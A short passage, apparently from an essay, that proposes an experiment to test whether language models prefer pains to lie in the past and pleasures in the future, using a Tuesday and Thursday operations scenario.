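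No one appears to have published a test of whether language models prefer pains to be past and pleasures to be future. The studies of money don't test this, because every payment in them is immediate or in the future. Researchers could adapt Wheeler's experiment with operations on Tuesday and Thursday, telling the model in different trials that it was Monday, Wednesday or Friday. If the model preferred the longer operation only on Wednesday, its answers would depend on the present moment. But it might have learned this pattern from what people have written about such cases, so researchers would also need less familiar examples.
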